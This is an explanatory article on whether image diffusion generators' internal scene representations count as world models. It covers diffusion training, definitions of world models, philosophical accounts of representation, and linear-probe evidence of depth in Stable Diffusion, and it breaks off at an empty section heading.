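# When Does an Image Generator's Internal Scene Structure Count as a World Model?

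## How image generators work and what "scene structure" refers to

An image generator is a neural network that produces a picture, usually from a written description called a prompt. Systems such as Stable Diffusion and FLUX learn to do this from very large collections of captioned pictures. Each of these pictures is a flat grid of coloured points, with no record of how far away anything was or where the light came from. Yet the generated images tend to look like views of a solid world, in which floors recede, near objects hide far ones and shadows mostly fall away from the light. Researchers have found information about the depicted scene inside these networks, but they disagree on whether it amounts to a model of the world or is a by-product of regularities the network learned among pixels.

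"Scene structure" means the facts about a scene that a picture depends on but does not record explicitly: the distance of each surface from the camera (its depth), the arrangement of the objects, which object each part of the image belongs to, and the direction of the light. Each of these facts is a scene variable. A photograph does not preserve all of them. In a simple camera, an object of height H at distance Z produces an image whose height is proportional to H/Z, so a two-metre pole ten metres away and a four-metre pole twenty metres away produce images of the same height. Telling them apart requires other clues and some knowledge of how scenes usually look.

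### Training and sampling

Most current image generators are diffusion models, networks that learn to remove noise from images. *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (Ho, Jain and Abbeel, 2020) showed that this method could produce high-quality pictures, and its version of the method is still the clearest starting point.

Training takes a photograph x₀ and a set of random numbers ε of the same size. It picks a step t between 1 and 1,000 at random and mixes the two:

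xₜ = √aₜ · x₀ + √(1 − aₜ) · ε

The number aₜ falls from nearly 1 at the first step to nearly 0 at the last. On Ho and colleagues' schedule the photograph's weight, √aₜ, is about 0.28 at step 500 and about 0.006 at step 1,000, where practically nothing but noise remains. The network receives the mixture xₜ and the step number, and outputs an estimate of the noise, ε̂(xₜ, t). The loss, which is the quantity that training lowers, is the squared error of that estimate, averaged over photographs, steps and draws of noise:

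L = average of ‖ε − ε̂(xₜ, t)‖²

Nothing in this formula mentions distance, objects or light.

An estimate of the noise also gives an estimate of the photograph, because removing the noise from the mixture leaves the photograph: x̂₀ = (xₜ − √(1 − aₜ) · ε̂) / √aₜ. When the noise is light, the task is mostly removing grain. When it is heavy, many different photographs could have produced the same mixture, and the estimate with the smallest expected squared error is the average of them all, each weighted by its probability. A network can come close to that average only if it has learned a lot about what photographs contain.

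Making a new image, which is called sampling, runs the other way. The program starts from pure noise at step 1,000 and repeats one small correction until it reaches step 0:

xₜ₋₁ = (xₜ − βₜ / √(1 − aₜ) · ε̂(xₜ, t)) / √(1 − βₜ) + σₜ · z

Here βₜ is the small amount of noise for step t (0.0001 at the first step, 0.02 at the last), and aₜ is the product of 1 − β over all steps up to t. The last term adds fresh noise z, of size σₜ, at every denoising step except the final one. Ho and colleagues observed that large-scale features appear first and details last. When they completed the same partly denoised image several times, the results shared only large-scale features if they started from an early, noisy stage, and differed only in fine detail if they started from a late one. The layout of a picture is therefore largely settled while the picture still looks like static.

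Newer generators use a simpler mixture. In *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis*, the paper behind Stable Diffusion 3, Esser, Kulal and colleagues (2024) joined photograph and noise by a straight line, zₜ = (1 − t) · x₀ + t · ε, with t between 0 and 1. They trained the network to predict the line's direction, ε − x₀. A straight path takes fewer steps to follow than a curved one. This method is called rectified flow or flow matching, and it has replaced noise prediction in leading systems, according to the survey *Visual Generation in the New Era* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026). The network still learns by distinguishing image from noise, and the term "diffusion model" commonly covers both methods.

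### The compressed latent space

A colour picture of 256 × 256 pixels holds 196,608 numbers, and most of the information in them is detail too fine for anyone to notice. In *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021) therefore use an autoencoder to compress pictures for the diffusion model. An encoder network turns the picture into a smaller grid of numbers, called the latent, and a decoder network rebuilds the picture from it. The autoencoder is trained to produce rebuilt pictures that look like the originals and have realistic local texture. It then stays fixed, and the diffusion model works only on latents, using the same formulas with a latent z in place of the photograph x. The decoder turns the finished latent into pixels in a single pass.

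*Scalable Diffusion Models with Transformers* (Peebles and Xie, 2022) uses a version that turns a 256 × 256 picture into a 32 × 32 grid with four numbers in each cell. The grid holds 4,096 numbers, one forty-eighth as many as the original picture. It keeps the picture's layout, with each cell corresponding roughly to an 8 × 8 block of pixels. Nearly all large image and video generators now work in a compressed space like this, according to the textbook *Generative Models* (2026), although a few experimental models go back to raw pixels.

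### Inside the network

For years the standard denoising network was the U-Net. It is built mainly from convolutions, small filters that slide across the grid and combine each cell with its neighbours. The grid shrinks in stages, so that the middle layers cover wide regions of the picture, and then grows back to full size. Shortcut connections carry fine detail from the shrinking stages to the growing ones. Ho and colleagues also included some self-attention, which lets every position draw on every other.

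Peebles and Xie replaced the U-Net with a transformer, the architecture behind large language models. Their diffusion transformer cuts the latent into patches, turns each patch into a vector called a token, adds a code for the patch's position, and passes the tokens through a stack of similar layers, each with self-attention. Image quality improved steadily as they gave the network more computation, and they concluded that the U-Net's built-in bias towards local structure (its inductive bias) was not crucial. Wu and colleagues describe the U-Net as "effectively retired" in state-of-the-art models.

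A network's activations are the numbers it computes between its input and its output. They are different from the latent, which the diffusion model takes in and gradually cleans up, though the two are easy to confuse. The largest of Peebles and Xie's models has 28 layers and 1,152 numbers per token, and with patches of two cells by two it uses 256 tokens for a 256 × 256 picture. The layers' outputs alone contain about 8.3 million activations at every denoising step, while the latent has 4,096 numbers. Researchers who refer to a generator's internal representation of a scene usually mean a pattern in these activations.

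Another textbook, *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026), says the diffusion transformer has no explicit spatial bias and so learns all spatial structure from data. This slightly overstates the case, because position codes mark where each patch sits and a convolutional autoencoder produced the latent. But these features only concern space in the plane of the picture. Neither the U-Net nor the transformer has a component reserved for distance or light, so any information about them in the activations comes from training.

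### How the prompt enters

A separate network, the text encoder, turns the prompt into a list of vectors. Rombach and colleagues fed these into the U-Net by cross-attention. The U-Net computes a query vector Q for each image position, and a key K and a value V for each word. Each position then receives softmax(QKᵀ/√d) · V, where d is the length of the vectors. This is an average of the words' values, weighted by how well each word's key matches the position's query. Information flows only from text to image. Esser and colleagues instead put text and image tokens into one sequence, with separate weights for each, so that the two can influence each other in every layer. Image generators usually use the step number to rescale activations throughout the network.

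One more device shapes almost every picture that people see. During training the network sometimes gets an empty prompt, so it can estimate noise with or without a description. Sampling then runs it both ways and exaggerates the difference:

ε̂ = ε̂(no prompt) + s · (ε̂(prompt) − ε̂(no prompt)), with s greater than 1

Classifier-free guidance makes pictures follow the prompt more closely and vary less, so the pictures are a deliberately skewed sample of what the network learned.

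### Which generators researchers can inspect

Reading or changing activations requires the network's weights, the learned numbers that define it. Rombach and colleagues released theirs, and Stable Diffusion's weights are also public. In *Beyond Surface Statistics*, Chen, Viégas and Wattenberg (2023) studied scene geometry in the first version of Stable Diffusion because it was open and millions of people used it. In *SDXL*, Podell, English and colleagues (2023) described a successor with a U-Net three times as large. They published its code and weights, and explicitly contrasted this with "black-box" generators.

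Developers have continued to release open models since the move to transformers. Qwen (2025), the model team of the Chinese company Alibaba, released Qwen-Image, a diffusion transformer with 20 billion parameters. In September 2026, Qwen released a version that both generates and edits images (TechNode, *Alibaba’s Qwen open-sources Qwen-Image-2.1 for unified image generation and editing*, 2026). The weights of its Turbo variant are available under a research licence. Black Forest Labs released *FLUX 3 Image Klein* (2026) in October, with 5.6 billion parameters and downloadable weights.

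Black Forest Labs builds that last model on what FLUX 3 learned from images, video and audio together, and credits video with adding "motion and physical dynamics". Unlike a single photograph, video from a moving camera shows the same scene from several places. Finding depth information inside such a model would therefore be weaker evidence about what flat pictures can teach than finding it in the first Stable Diffusion.

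The leading commercial systems, Google's Nano Banana and OpenAI's GPT-Image-2, are closed. Wu and colleagues note that almost nothing has been published about how they work, and conjecture that each may be a loop in which a language model plans the picture, a renderer draws it and a checker sends failures back. If so, the planner or the checker might be partly responsible for a correct shadow, and outsiders cannot find out whether it was. Experiments on internals therefore use open models, and their findings may not hold for the commercial ones.

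### Scene or surface

An image generator given the prompt "a long tiled corridor" will usually draw rows of tiles that converge towards one point, as perspective requires. Quite different computations could produce this result. The network's activations might encode the distance of each stretch of floor, which later layers use to draw more distant tiles smaller. Alternatively, the network may have learned that in pictures of corridors, tiles shrink towards the middle of the frame, edges slant inwards and contrast fades, without representing distance at all. Such regularities among pixels, patches and words are called surface statistics, and a network can learn them without representing the scene behind them. Chen and colleagues describe the two possibilities as superficial correlations between pixel values and words, and "an underlying model of objects".

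A picture alone seldom shows whether the generator represents the scene's geometry or only regularities in pixels. The training photographs were views of real scenes, so their pixels reflect geometry, and a network that has learned enough pixel regularities will reproduce correct perspective wherever the training pictures were plentiful. The distinction is also not sharp. Suppose a network combines what it has learned about size, haze and overlap into one number for each position, and that number rises and falls with distance. The network learned all of this from pixels, yet the number looks very much like depth. This is why researchers examine activations directly, using simple functions called probes to try to read scene variables from them, and why it matters how one defines a "world model".

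### A sun, a pole and its shadow

The difference can be calculated in a small example from *Can Diffusion Models Learn Hidden Inter-Feature Rules Behind Images?* (2025). Han, Han and colleagues had noticed that two large open generators, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and Flux.1 Dev, drew the shadows of buildings in wrong directions or as mirror copies of the buildings. They reduced the problem to a sun, an upright pole and the pole's shadow on level ground.

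The sun stands at a horizontal distance l1 from the pole and at a height h1 above the pole's top. The pole has height h2, and the shadow has length l2. A coarse rule holds that sun and shadow lie on opposite sides of the pole. The fine rule is that the centre of the sun, the top of the pole and the tip of the shadow lie on one straight line. Going down that line from the sun, a ray drops by h1 while it travels l1 sideways to the pole's top, and then by h2 while it travels a further l2 to the ground. A straight line has the same slope all the way, so h1/l1 = h2/l2, and therefore

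l2 = l1 × h2 / h1

With l1 = 4, h1 = 2 and h2 = 1, the shadow is 2 long. Raise the sun to h1 = 4 and the shadow shrinks to 1. (The sun in this example is a disc at a modest distance, more like a street lamp. The real sun is so remote that only the angle of its rays matters, and the ratio h1/l1 plays that part here.)

A network might instead have learned only two rules from pictures: shadows point away from the bright disc, and they get shorter as the disc climbs. When the sun rises from 2 to 4, this network might draw a shadow of 1.5. That is shorter than before, and few viewers would object to it, but a network that represented l1, h1 and h2 and combined them correctly would draw a shadow of 1. The difference is clearer if the sun also moves outwards, to h1 = 4 and l1 = 8. The shadow should then be 2, the same length as at the start, but the second rule predicts a shorter one because the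 sun is twice as high.

Even so, shadow lengths in finished pictures are imperfect evidence. A network trained on images with the sun at every height and distance could produce the right length by interpolating between similar examples. And a network whose activations held the right values might still lose accuracy when producing the pixels, for instance through the autoencoder's compression. Han and colleagues avoided that complication in their main experiments by training small models directly on pixels.

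## What "world model" can mean for a system that invents its scenes

Whether an image generator has a world model depends on what happens inside it and on what "world model" means. Researchers use the term in at least three senses, and under one of them no generator of still images could qualify, regardless of what anyone finds in its activations.

### Three senses of the term

The oldest sense comes from the psychologist Kenneth Craik, who wrote in *The Nature of Explanation* (1943) that an organism with a "small-scale model" of reality in its head can try out alternatives and react to situations before they arise. He divided reasoning into three steps: translating outside events into symbols, deriving further symbols from these, and translating the result back. An engineer can use these steps to check whether a bridge would bear a train without building the bridge.

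For Craik, a model is a physical system with "a similar relation-structure" to the process it imitates. It works like that process in the respects that matter at the moment, but need not look like it. His example was Kelvin's tide predictor, a machine of pulleys and levers that combines oscillations of several frequencies to reproduce the rise and fall of the sea at a given place. A painting of the harbour looks more like the sea but can't predict the tide. By this standard, realistic pictures are weak evidence that a generator has a world model, and so are unconnected facts about the scene in its activations. Its internal quantities would have to depend on one another as the real ones do. In the example of the sun and the pole, raising the internal value for the sun's height from 2 to 4 would have to cut the shadow from 2 to 1.

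A narrower sense comes from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards which actions to take. There a world model predicts what the environment will do next, given an action. Ha and Schmidhuber (2018), in *World Models*, built a well-known example for a car-racing game. One network compressed each frame of the game into 32 numbers, called z. Another predicted the z of the next frame by estimating

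P(next z | current z, action, memory of earlier frames)

A controller with only 867 parameters then steered the car. Given only the compressed current frame, it averaged 632 points over 100 trials and wobbled on sharp corners. With the predictor's memory added, it averaged 906, above the 900 needed to solve the game. Ha and Schmidhuber attributed the difference to the compressed frame capturing only "a representation at a moment in time". A still-image generator has at best the equivalent of that compressed frame.

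Zidan, Pan and colleagues (2026) keep this core in their survey, also titled *World Models*. They list three properties that distinguish a world model from other predictive models: its predictions depend on actions, it can run forward over many steps, and something downstream uses the predictions to make decisions. Other recent definitions are similarly strict. *WorldFoundry* (2026) requires a persistent state that changes under interventions and takes in new observations. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (Physical Intelligence Team, Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) defines a world model as a compressed model of the physical world's "state transition processes".

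A still-image generator fails all of these. Its sampling procedure runs in steps, but each step produces a cleaner version of the same picture, not a later moment in the scene. The program ordinarily discards the activations after each step and passes on only the latent, so no internal state persists. Generators that also edit pictures come a little closer. A user can request the next observation given an action, such as "the same table after someone knocks the cup over", and feed each result back in. But only a picture carries over from one edit to the next, so the generator has to reinvent anything hidden behind the cup.

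The remaining sense requires only that a network represent the current state of an environment. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) includes this sense by defining a world model as a learned representation that "captures aspects of an environment's structure ..." to support understanding, prediction or decisions. Because of the "or", a network that contains information about depth and layout can qualify without representing dynamics.

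Some classifications don't consider what a model represents internally. World Labs' *Renderers, Simulators, Planners, and the Loop That Connects Them* (2026) sorts world models by what they output. Renderers output pixels, simulators output the state of the world, and planners output actions. The company, which builds 3D world generators, treats image generation as rendering. It writes that a renderer "produces what a viewer would see, not what is" and has no explicit understanding of three-dimensional structure. That may be right about explicit structure, but the output alone cannot establish what the activations contain. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* makes much the same objection, that a classification by outputs covers the ways of decoding a representation but leaves open what the representation is.

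### A definition in terms of activations

Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) give the most exact account of the weaker sense in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* They address only the question of when a network represents a state of the world, deliberately leaving actions and their effects for later work.

Their definition starts from a world W. An observation function α turns a state of the world into input data X, and a network f turns the input into an output Y. Their illustration is a robot vacuum cleaner, where W is a living room, α is the camera, and f turns camera images into motor commands. To look inside the network, they cut it in two at some layer. The part before the cut, f₁, computes activations Z from the input, and the part after it, f₂, computes the output from the activations:

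f = f₂ ∘ f₁

The circle means that the function on the right comes first.

A world model M is a simplified description of the world that one can reach by two routes. The modelling function φ₁ goes there directly, as a person would who looked at the living room and marked the robot's position on a floor plan. The readout g gets there from the activations. The activations contain the world model if both routes give the same answer:

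φ₁ = g ∘ f₁ ∘ α

Measuring the world directly gives the same result as observing it, running the first part of the network on that observation, and then reading out the activations.

Both φ₁ and g must be simple functions. Otherwise every network would qualify, since one could pick any g and define φ₁ as its output. Usually, g is a linear function, a weighted sum of activations, which makes it a linear probe. For φ₁, the usual requirement is that a person can understand it, which Li and colleagues admit is somewhat vague.

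Applied to a diffusion model and depth, the symbols have these meanings:

| Symbol | General meaning | In an image generator |
|---|---|---|
| W | World | Real scenes, each with a camera in it |
| α | Observation function | Taking the photograph, compressing it to a latent and mixing in noise |
| X | Input | The noisy latent, with the step number and the prompt |
| f | Network | One pass through the denoising network |
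| Y | Output | The estimate of the noise |
| f₁ | Part before the cut | The layers up to a chosen layer |
| Z | Activations | That layer's output (294,912 numbers in Peebles and Xie's largest model) |
| f₂ | Part after the cut | The remaining layers |
| M | World model | A depth map, with one distance for each patch of the picture |
| φ₁ | Modelling function | Measuring those distances in the scene, for instance with a laser scanner |
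| g | Readout | A linear function from activations to distances |

A proper cut must include all the information crossing that point in the network, which complicates the choice of Z in diffusion models. In a U-Net, shortcut connections carry information around the middle layers, so those layers alone do not form a complete Z. The latent also goes from one denoising step to the next without passing through any layer, which matters when tracing an activation's effect on the finished picture.

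The other complication is that at the noisiest steps, the input contains almost nothing of the photograph. Whatever f₁ computes, no readout can recover the distances in that particular room beyond what can be inferred from the prompt and from what is typical of rooms. The equation can therefore hold only at steps where enough of the photograph remains.

### Conditions that exclude trivial cases

Even with simple functions, the equation holds in cases that nobody would find interesting. Li and colleagues therefore define several further conditions.

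A world model is learned if no comparably simple function could read it straight from the input. Suppose every picture of the pole shows it with the same width and colour, standing on the same ground line against a plain sky. Adding up the dark pixels above the ground line then gives the pole's height. That sum is a linear function of the picture, so a linear probe that finds the height in the activations would show only that the network had preserved it. Li and colleagues warn that such cases are more common than they seem. For instance, counts of which words occur near each other already contain a rough linear model of facts about geography and society, before any neural network processes them. One safeguard they take from earlier work on probing is to replace f₁ with a random function and check whether the same kind of readout still succeeds.

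The condition that a world model be emergent does the same job at the other end of the network. No simple function should be able to read M from the output. In a network trained to estimate depth from photographs, the output is a depth map, so finding depth in the layers just before it is no surprise. An image generator is a better case, because its output leads to a picture, and a picture does not list distances. The same shade of grey can belong to a near wall or a distant one. The colour of each patch, by contrast, would not be emergent, since the output practically contains it. ("Emergent" has nothing to do here with abilities that appear suddenly during training.)

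Neither condition connects M to what the network does next. Li and colleagues imagine activations in two parts, Z₁ and Z₂, with a perfect world model in Z₁ and an f₂ that reads only Z₂. A probe would find the world model, and deleting it would change nothing. To exclude this case, they pick out one aspect A of the output, with a function h that extracts it, and call the world model causal if some function φ₂ predicts that aspect from M:

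h ∘ f₂ = φ₂ ∘ g

The aspect must also vary between inputs, since anything "predicts" a constant. One example is a single neuron in a network trained on Amazon reviews, whose activation tracked whether a review was positive. The network generated negative text when the researchers who found the neuron fixed it at zero, and positive text when they fixed it at one. In an image generator, A could be how near each object appears in the picture, and h could be a person or program that judges this.

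On ordinary inputs, this equation can hold by correlation alone. If Z₁ and Z₂ both vary with the scene, M in the unused part still predicts the output well. Li and colleagues therefore recommend testing the equation on activations that no real input would produce. An intervention creates such activations by changing the readable depth while leaving the rest of Z unchanged. The test is whether the picture changes to match the new depth.

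A causally complete world model determines the whole output, so that φ₂ ∘ g = f₂. This condition excludes cases in which M has some influence but other mechanisms mostly determine the output. Small networks trained on arithmetic can meet it, but a depth map in an image generator never could, because distances do not determine colours. Li and colleagues think it unlikely that anyone will find a complete world model even in ChatGPT.

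Their last term, "local", relaxes the definition so that a world model can hold for only a subset of the world. They suspect this is the most one can hope for in general-purpose systems. The same is probably true of image generators, whose training pictures include microscope images and flat diagrams as well as rooms and streets. The term still guards against finding a world model in pictures of bedrooms and claiming that the network has one for everything.

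All these equations need to hold only approximately, so a network can combine a world model with simpler rules. Li and colleagues take an approximate fit as evidence of a world model that explains part of the behaviour. A network trained on moves in the board game Othello had an internal model of the board but also relied on brittle rules of thumb. Similarly, an image generator could use both depth information and surface statistics to produce the same corridor.

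### What could the internal state be wrong about?

The definition has a gap for image generators, because φ₁ starts from a world. In training, nearly every noised photograph came from a real scene, so the readout is wrong if it gives three metres for a wall that stood six metres from the camera. In sampling, the network starts from random numbers and then receives a partly denoised latent that no camera produced. The readout may still give three metres for a chair, but there is no real chair whose distance could be checked. One can therefore compute the right-hand side of φ₁ = g ∘ f₁ ∘ α, but there is no real scene in which to measure the left-hand side.

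Philosophers generally take a representation to be something that stands for something else, and many add that it must be capable of being wrong. Harding applied such requirements to neural networks in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*. By her account, activations represent a property if they meet three criteria: they carry information about it, the system uses that information for its task, and, in the wording of *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024), they could in principle misrepresent it.

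The philosopher William Ramsey asks what a state must do to count as a representation, a question he calls the Job Description Challenge. He thinks reliable response is not enough. As Ward (2026) explains in *Directive representation and the Job Description Challenge*, the immune system responds reliably to infections, but nobody would say that its job is to represent them. (Some philosophers think Ramsey dismisses such detectors too quickly.) A popular reply to the challenge is that a representation can occur when the thing it represents is absent. A person can imagine a bagel when there is no bagel in the room, and this separation also makes error possible. On this view, a depth state that occurs during sampling meets a condition that a mere detector does not, because it occurs with no scene in front of any camera.

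But a system can imagine a bagel without being mistaken about one, so we still can't say when a sampled state is wrong. Nicholas Shea's theory partly answers this. According to Calder and Lee's review of his book *Representation in Cognitive Science*, Shea holds that content explains something only if the system meets two conditions. It must have a function stabilised by evolution, survival or learning from feedback, and its internal states must have a relation to the world that it can exploit, such as a correlation or a matching structure. Whether the system represents the world correctly then explains whether it succeeds or fails.

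A diffusion model learns from feedback during training, and it succeeds when its error in estimating noise is small. An internal state that tracks depth would get its content from real scenes, provided that it helped to lower that error. One could test this with photographs of rooms where the distances are known. The noise estimate should be worse where the depth readout is wrong. If it isn't, the state correlates with depth but doesn't contribute to the model's success in the way Shea's theory requires.

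Sampling needs a different standard, which the distinction between descriptive and directive states supplies. A descriptive state is true or false of the world, while a directive state specifies what a system should do and can be satisfied or unsatisfied. Ward's example is a blueprint, which isn't false just because the house doesn't exist yet. If the builder puts the door in the wrong wall, the house has failed to match the blueprint. Ward also reports a related remark by Ramsey, that one can infer either that a target is like its representation or that it is to be made like it. On this reading, an internal depth map during sampling is a plan for the picture. If the map places the chair in front of the table and the finished picture shows the table hiding the chair, the plan was not satisfied.

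Ward also sets a condition that would exclude many supposed plans. A directive state counts as a representation only if it can bring about its outcome through different behaviours. Otherwise it is a trigger, like the heartbeat, which distributes oxygen without representing a command to do so. This condition gives a usable test for an image generator. Nearness shows up as overlap in one picture, as larger size in another, and as less haze in a landscape. An internal state would pass if it produced whichever of these the scene required. A direction in the activations that only blurred the background, whatever the picture showed, would be a trigger for blur.

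A weakness of the directive reading is that one picture can fit several incompatible plans. A short pole nearby and a tall one far away, for example, can look the same. Comparing the internal state with the finished picture will therefore catch a wrong ordering of objects more reliably than a wrong measurement in metres.

One kind of error can be found without comparing the internal state to a real scene or a finished picture. Suppose the activations encode the sun's distance as 4, its height above the pole as 2, the pole's height as 1 and the shadow's length as 3. If the ground is level and light travels in straight lines, the first three values require a shadow length of 2, so the state cannot correctly describe any such scene.

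One position would remove the problem. Ruyant argues in *What do Large Language Models Represent?* that language models represent a class of appropriate texts, not the world directly, and that people mostly use them to produce fictitious members of that class. By analogy, an image generator would represent the class of acceptable pictures, and an impossible shadow would be an error about which pictures are acceptable. This fits what the training loss measures, but the network might still need depth information to represent the class of photographs accurately.

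*Representation in large language models* (2025) instead rejects the requirement that a representation could be wrong. It argues that representation and misrepresentation alone do not explain anything, so a test for representation need not include misrepresentation. Accepting this is a bigger problem for experiments than for philosophy, because nobody can check a readout that nothing could contradict. A practical approach is to fit the readout g on noised photographs of real scenes with measured distances, then judge sampled states by the pictures they lead to and by whether they are consistent with one another.

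### Five criteria and what follows from what

Li and colleagues' conditions cover whether scene variables are present in the activations and whether the network uses them. Craik's sense also requires that the variables be connected as they are in the world, so that one can try out alternatives. Putting the two together gives five criteria for an image generator:

1. Decodability: a simple function can read scene variables, such as depth, from the activations.
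2. Use: the network relies on those variables to make the image, so that changing them changes the picture accordingly.
3. Separation: the network compresses scenes into a few factors, such as viewpoint, shape and lighting, and separate internal coordinates control them.
4. Consistency: after an edit to one thing in a scene, everything that depends on it changes to match, and the rest stays the same.
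5. Inference: what the network learned gives correct results in situations that its training pictures did not cover.

A probe can decode information from a model that the model does not use. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) distinguishes forming a representation from using it downstream, and notes that probing alone cannot establish use. So even a very accurate depth probe would not settle whether the second criterion is met.

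If a network uses a scene variable, that variable can be decoded from its activations, with two qualifications. First, changing the activations can alter the picture without showing that the network uses a scene variable. Pushing them in some direction might darken the left side of every image even though that direction never tracks the light in normal operation. Second, the network might store the variable in a form that no linear probe can read, so a failed probe is weak evidence that the variable is absent.

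Separation is an even stronger condition. If one coordinate controls the lighting and another controls the viewpoint, the network uses both variables, and each can be read directly from its coordinate. But a network could also use depth and lighting without separating them, by mixing both across the same coordinates. A researcher who establishes separation only with probes, without intervening, has shown that the variables can be decoded from separate coordinates, but not that the network uses them.

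Consistency and inference concern results. Neither strictly implies any of the internal criteria, and meeting the internal criteria does not guarantee good results. A network might use depth to set the sizes of objects but ignore it when drawing their shadows. It would then satisfy the use criterion for size but fail a consistency test when someone moved a lamp. Consistency in familiar scenes does not imply inference either. After training on thousands of examples, a network can correctly shorten a shadow when the sun climbs, yet get the shadow wrong when the sun climbs and moves away at the same time. Inductive bias probes are meant to test inference by examining how a trained network extends a few new examples.

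### A lookup table that draws perfectly

Li and colleagues use tic-tac-toe to illustrate the gap between results and internal states. A program that stored every sequence of moves with the resulting board would never make a mistake. But they find it unhelpful to say that the program has a model of the game, because it only looks up the matching entry.

The same program is conceivable for pictures. It would store a flawless image for every combination of prompt and random starting noise, and another for every edit anyone might request. Every shadow would fall correctly, even after someone moved the lamp. The program would pass any consistency or inference test whose cases were in the table, yet nothing in it would correspond to the lamp. Changing one row would alter one picture and leave every other picture of the same room unchanged. Whoever filled in the table would have needed real scenes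 or a good model of them, but the table would contain neither.

Nobody could build a complete table with an entry for every prompt. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10⁴⁰ ten-word prompts, while Qwen-Image has 20 billion (2 × 10¹⁰) parameters. A real generator must compress, so a complete table can't explain what it does. But compression doesn't show that the generator models scenes, because surface statistics are compact too. The rule "tiles shrink towards the middle of the frame" takes little storage and covers many corridors.

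The opposing view is that a system's behaviour determines whether it has a world model. Li and colleagues contrast their position with work by Keyon Vafa, Jake Bruce, Yann LeCun and others, which they see as assuming that perfect accuracy on a task is enough. *From Generative Engines to Actionable Simulators* (2026) defines a true world model by "how reliably it supports intervention, reasoning, and decision-making". On this view, realistic output is not enough, but nobody needs to examine the network's internals.

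There is a good case for judging whether a system has a world model by its behaviour alone. A lookup table can pass only tests drawn from a list that someone could have stored, so testing a system of limited size on enough new combinations rules out the table and most crude rules. Internal criteria depend on the choice of readout, and "simple" or "understandable to a person" may reflect the researcher's habits more than the network's workings. Outsiders can also examine only the behaviour of closed commercial systems.

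Li and colleagues reply that people in this debate are arguing about how systems work, and often about whether good performance will continue beyond the current tests. A finite set of successes can't settle whether it will, but knowing the mechanism would help predict where performance breaks down. The two sides mostly agree about systems that fail, but they disagree about a generator that handles every new scene correctly when every attempt to read depth or light from its activations has failed. By Li and colleagues' definition, nobody would have shown that this generator has a world model. Someone who judges by behaviour would conclude that it has one and that the probes were too simple to find it.

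## First criterion: scene variables can be read from the activations

A scene variable is decodable if a simple function, fitted on some pictures, can predict it from the network's activations on other pictures. This function, Li and colleagues' readout g, is usually a linear probe. *Do Foundation Models Know Geometry?* (2026), which probes vision models for continuous geometric quantities, traces the method to Alain and Bengio, who used it to interpret networks' intermediate layers.

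### How a linear probe works

At each position p in a layer's grid, the network computes a list of activations, z₁(p) to z_c(p). A linear probe for depth multiplies each of them by a weight and adds up the results:

d̂(p) = w₁·z₁(p) + w₂·z₂(p) + … + w_c·z_c(p) + b

With activations of 2, 0.5 and 1, weights of 1.5, −2 and 0.5, and b = 0, the predicted depth is 3 − 1 + 0.5 = 2.5. Training adjusts the weights w and the constant b, but not the generator, to bring the predictions as close as possible to the known depths in the training pictures. For a yes-or-no variable, such as whether a position belongs to the main object, the probe computes one sum for each answer and converts the two sums into probabilities.

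A probe of this kind reads the activations at one position at a time. It cannot compare a floor tile with the wall behind it, so the generator must already have made any comparison that depth requires. However, if the activations at a position encode where in the frame it lies, the probe can still score above chance by using a crude regularity, predicting that positions low in the frame are near.

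### Depth and objects in Stable Diffusion

The debate about image generators largely goes back to the probes that Chen and colleagues trained on version 1.4 of Stable Diffusion. They generated 1,000 images in 15 denoising steps each. No one can measure distances in an invented scene, so they took their labels from two other networks. MiDaS estimates relative depth from a single picture, and TRACER outlines the most eye-catching object. They then discarded offensive images, visibly corrupted ones (about a tenth of the total), pictures without depth, such as comic art, and pictures in which TRACER found no object. They used 246 of the remaining 617 images for training and 371 for testing. They trained a separate probe for each of the U-Net's 16 self-attention layers at each of the 15 steps.

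For the main object, they scored the overlap between the predicted region A and the labelled region B with the Dice coefficient, 2|A∩B| / (|A| + |B|), which is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for no overlap. For depth, they used the root-mean-square error, which is on MiDaS's relative scale, not in metres, so it can be compared only with other errors on that scale.

| Activations probed | Denoising step | Main object (Dice, higher is better) | Depth (error, lower is better) |
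|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion network | 5 of 15 | 0.84 | 0.53 |
| Diffusion network | 15 of 15 | 0.85 | 0.47 |
| Autoencoder | 5 of 15 | 0.15 | 0.96 |
| Autoencoder | 15 of 15 | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| Diffusion network with random weights | 15 of 15 | 0.30 | 0.95 |

Some of these probes worked on a grid of only 16 × 16 positions, each covering 32 × 32 pixels of the picture, but their outlines still included people's limbs and chair legs.

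Li and colleagues recommend the network with random weights as a safeguard. With hundreds of activations per position, some weighted sum might fit the labels by accident. If that were the explanation here, the random network should have done about as well, but it did far worse.

Checking Li and colleagues' "learned" condition requires knowing whether depth was already easy to read in the compressed picture, so Chen and colleagues probed a self-attention layer in the autoencoder. Once the latent was clean, the main object was fairly easy to read there, but the error for depth was only slightly lower than with random weights. The diffusion network had evidently put depth into a much more readable form. The control shows that a linear function finds little depth information in that autoencoder layer. It does not show that the autoencoder lost the information, since MiDaS recovers depth from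 the decoded picture.

The U-Net's convolutional layers gave weaker results than its self-attention layers. The convolutional results improved only where the grid had shrunk to 8 × 8, so that a 3 × 3 filter covered a large part of the image. Chen and colleagues take this to mean that encoding depth requires information from the whole image. If so, the probe was not simply responding to local texture, though it could still have been responding to regularities that span the whole frame.

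### Depth before the picture is visible

The probes improved rapidly over the first five denoising steps and hardly at all afterwards. In one example, a probe recovered the outline of the main object from the activations at step 2. In another, a probe recovered the layout of a hotel room at step 5. Images decoded from the latents at these steps look like static to a person. The outside network TRACER could not find the object at step 2 either, and MiDaS, also an outside network, could not estimate the hotel room's depth until step 11.

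This is good evidence that the probes do not depend on a visible, finished picture. But the comparison favours the probes, because each was trained on activations from its own step, while MiDaS and TRACER were trained on natural images and then applied to noisy ones. A fairer test would give MiDaS the network's own estimate of the finished picture, x̂₀, which is blurry at early steps but has most of the noise removed. Ho and colleagues observed that large-scale features appear first in sampling, so this estimate might already show the layout. The early results therefore establish that the layout is settled and readable by step 5, but not whether the network encodes it as distances or as an arrangement of light and dark areas from which distances can be guessed.

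### Photographs with known answers

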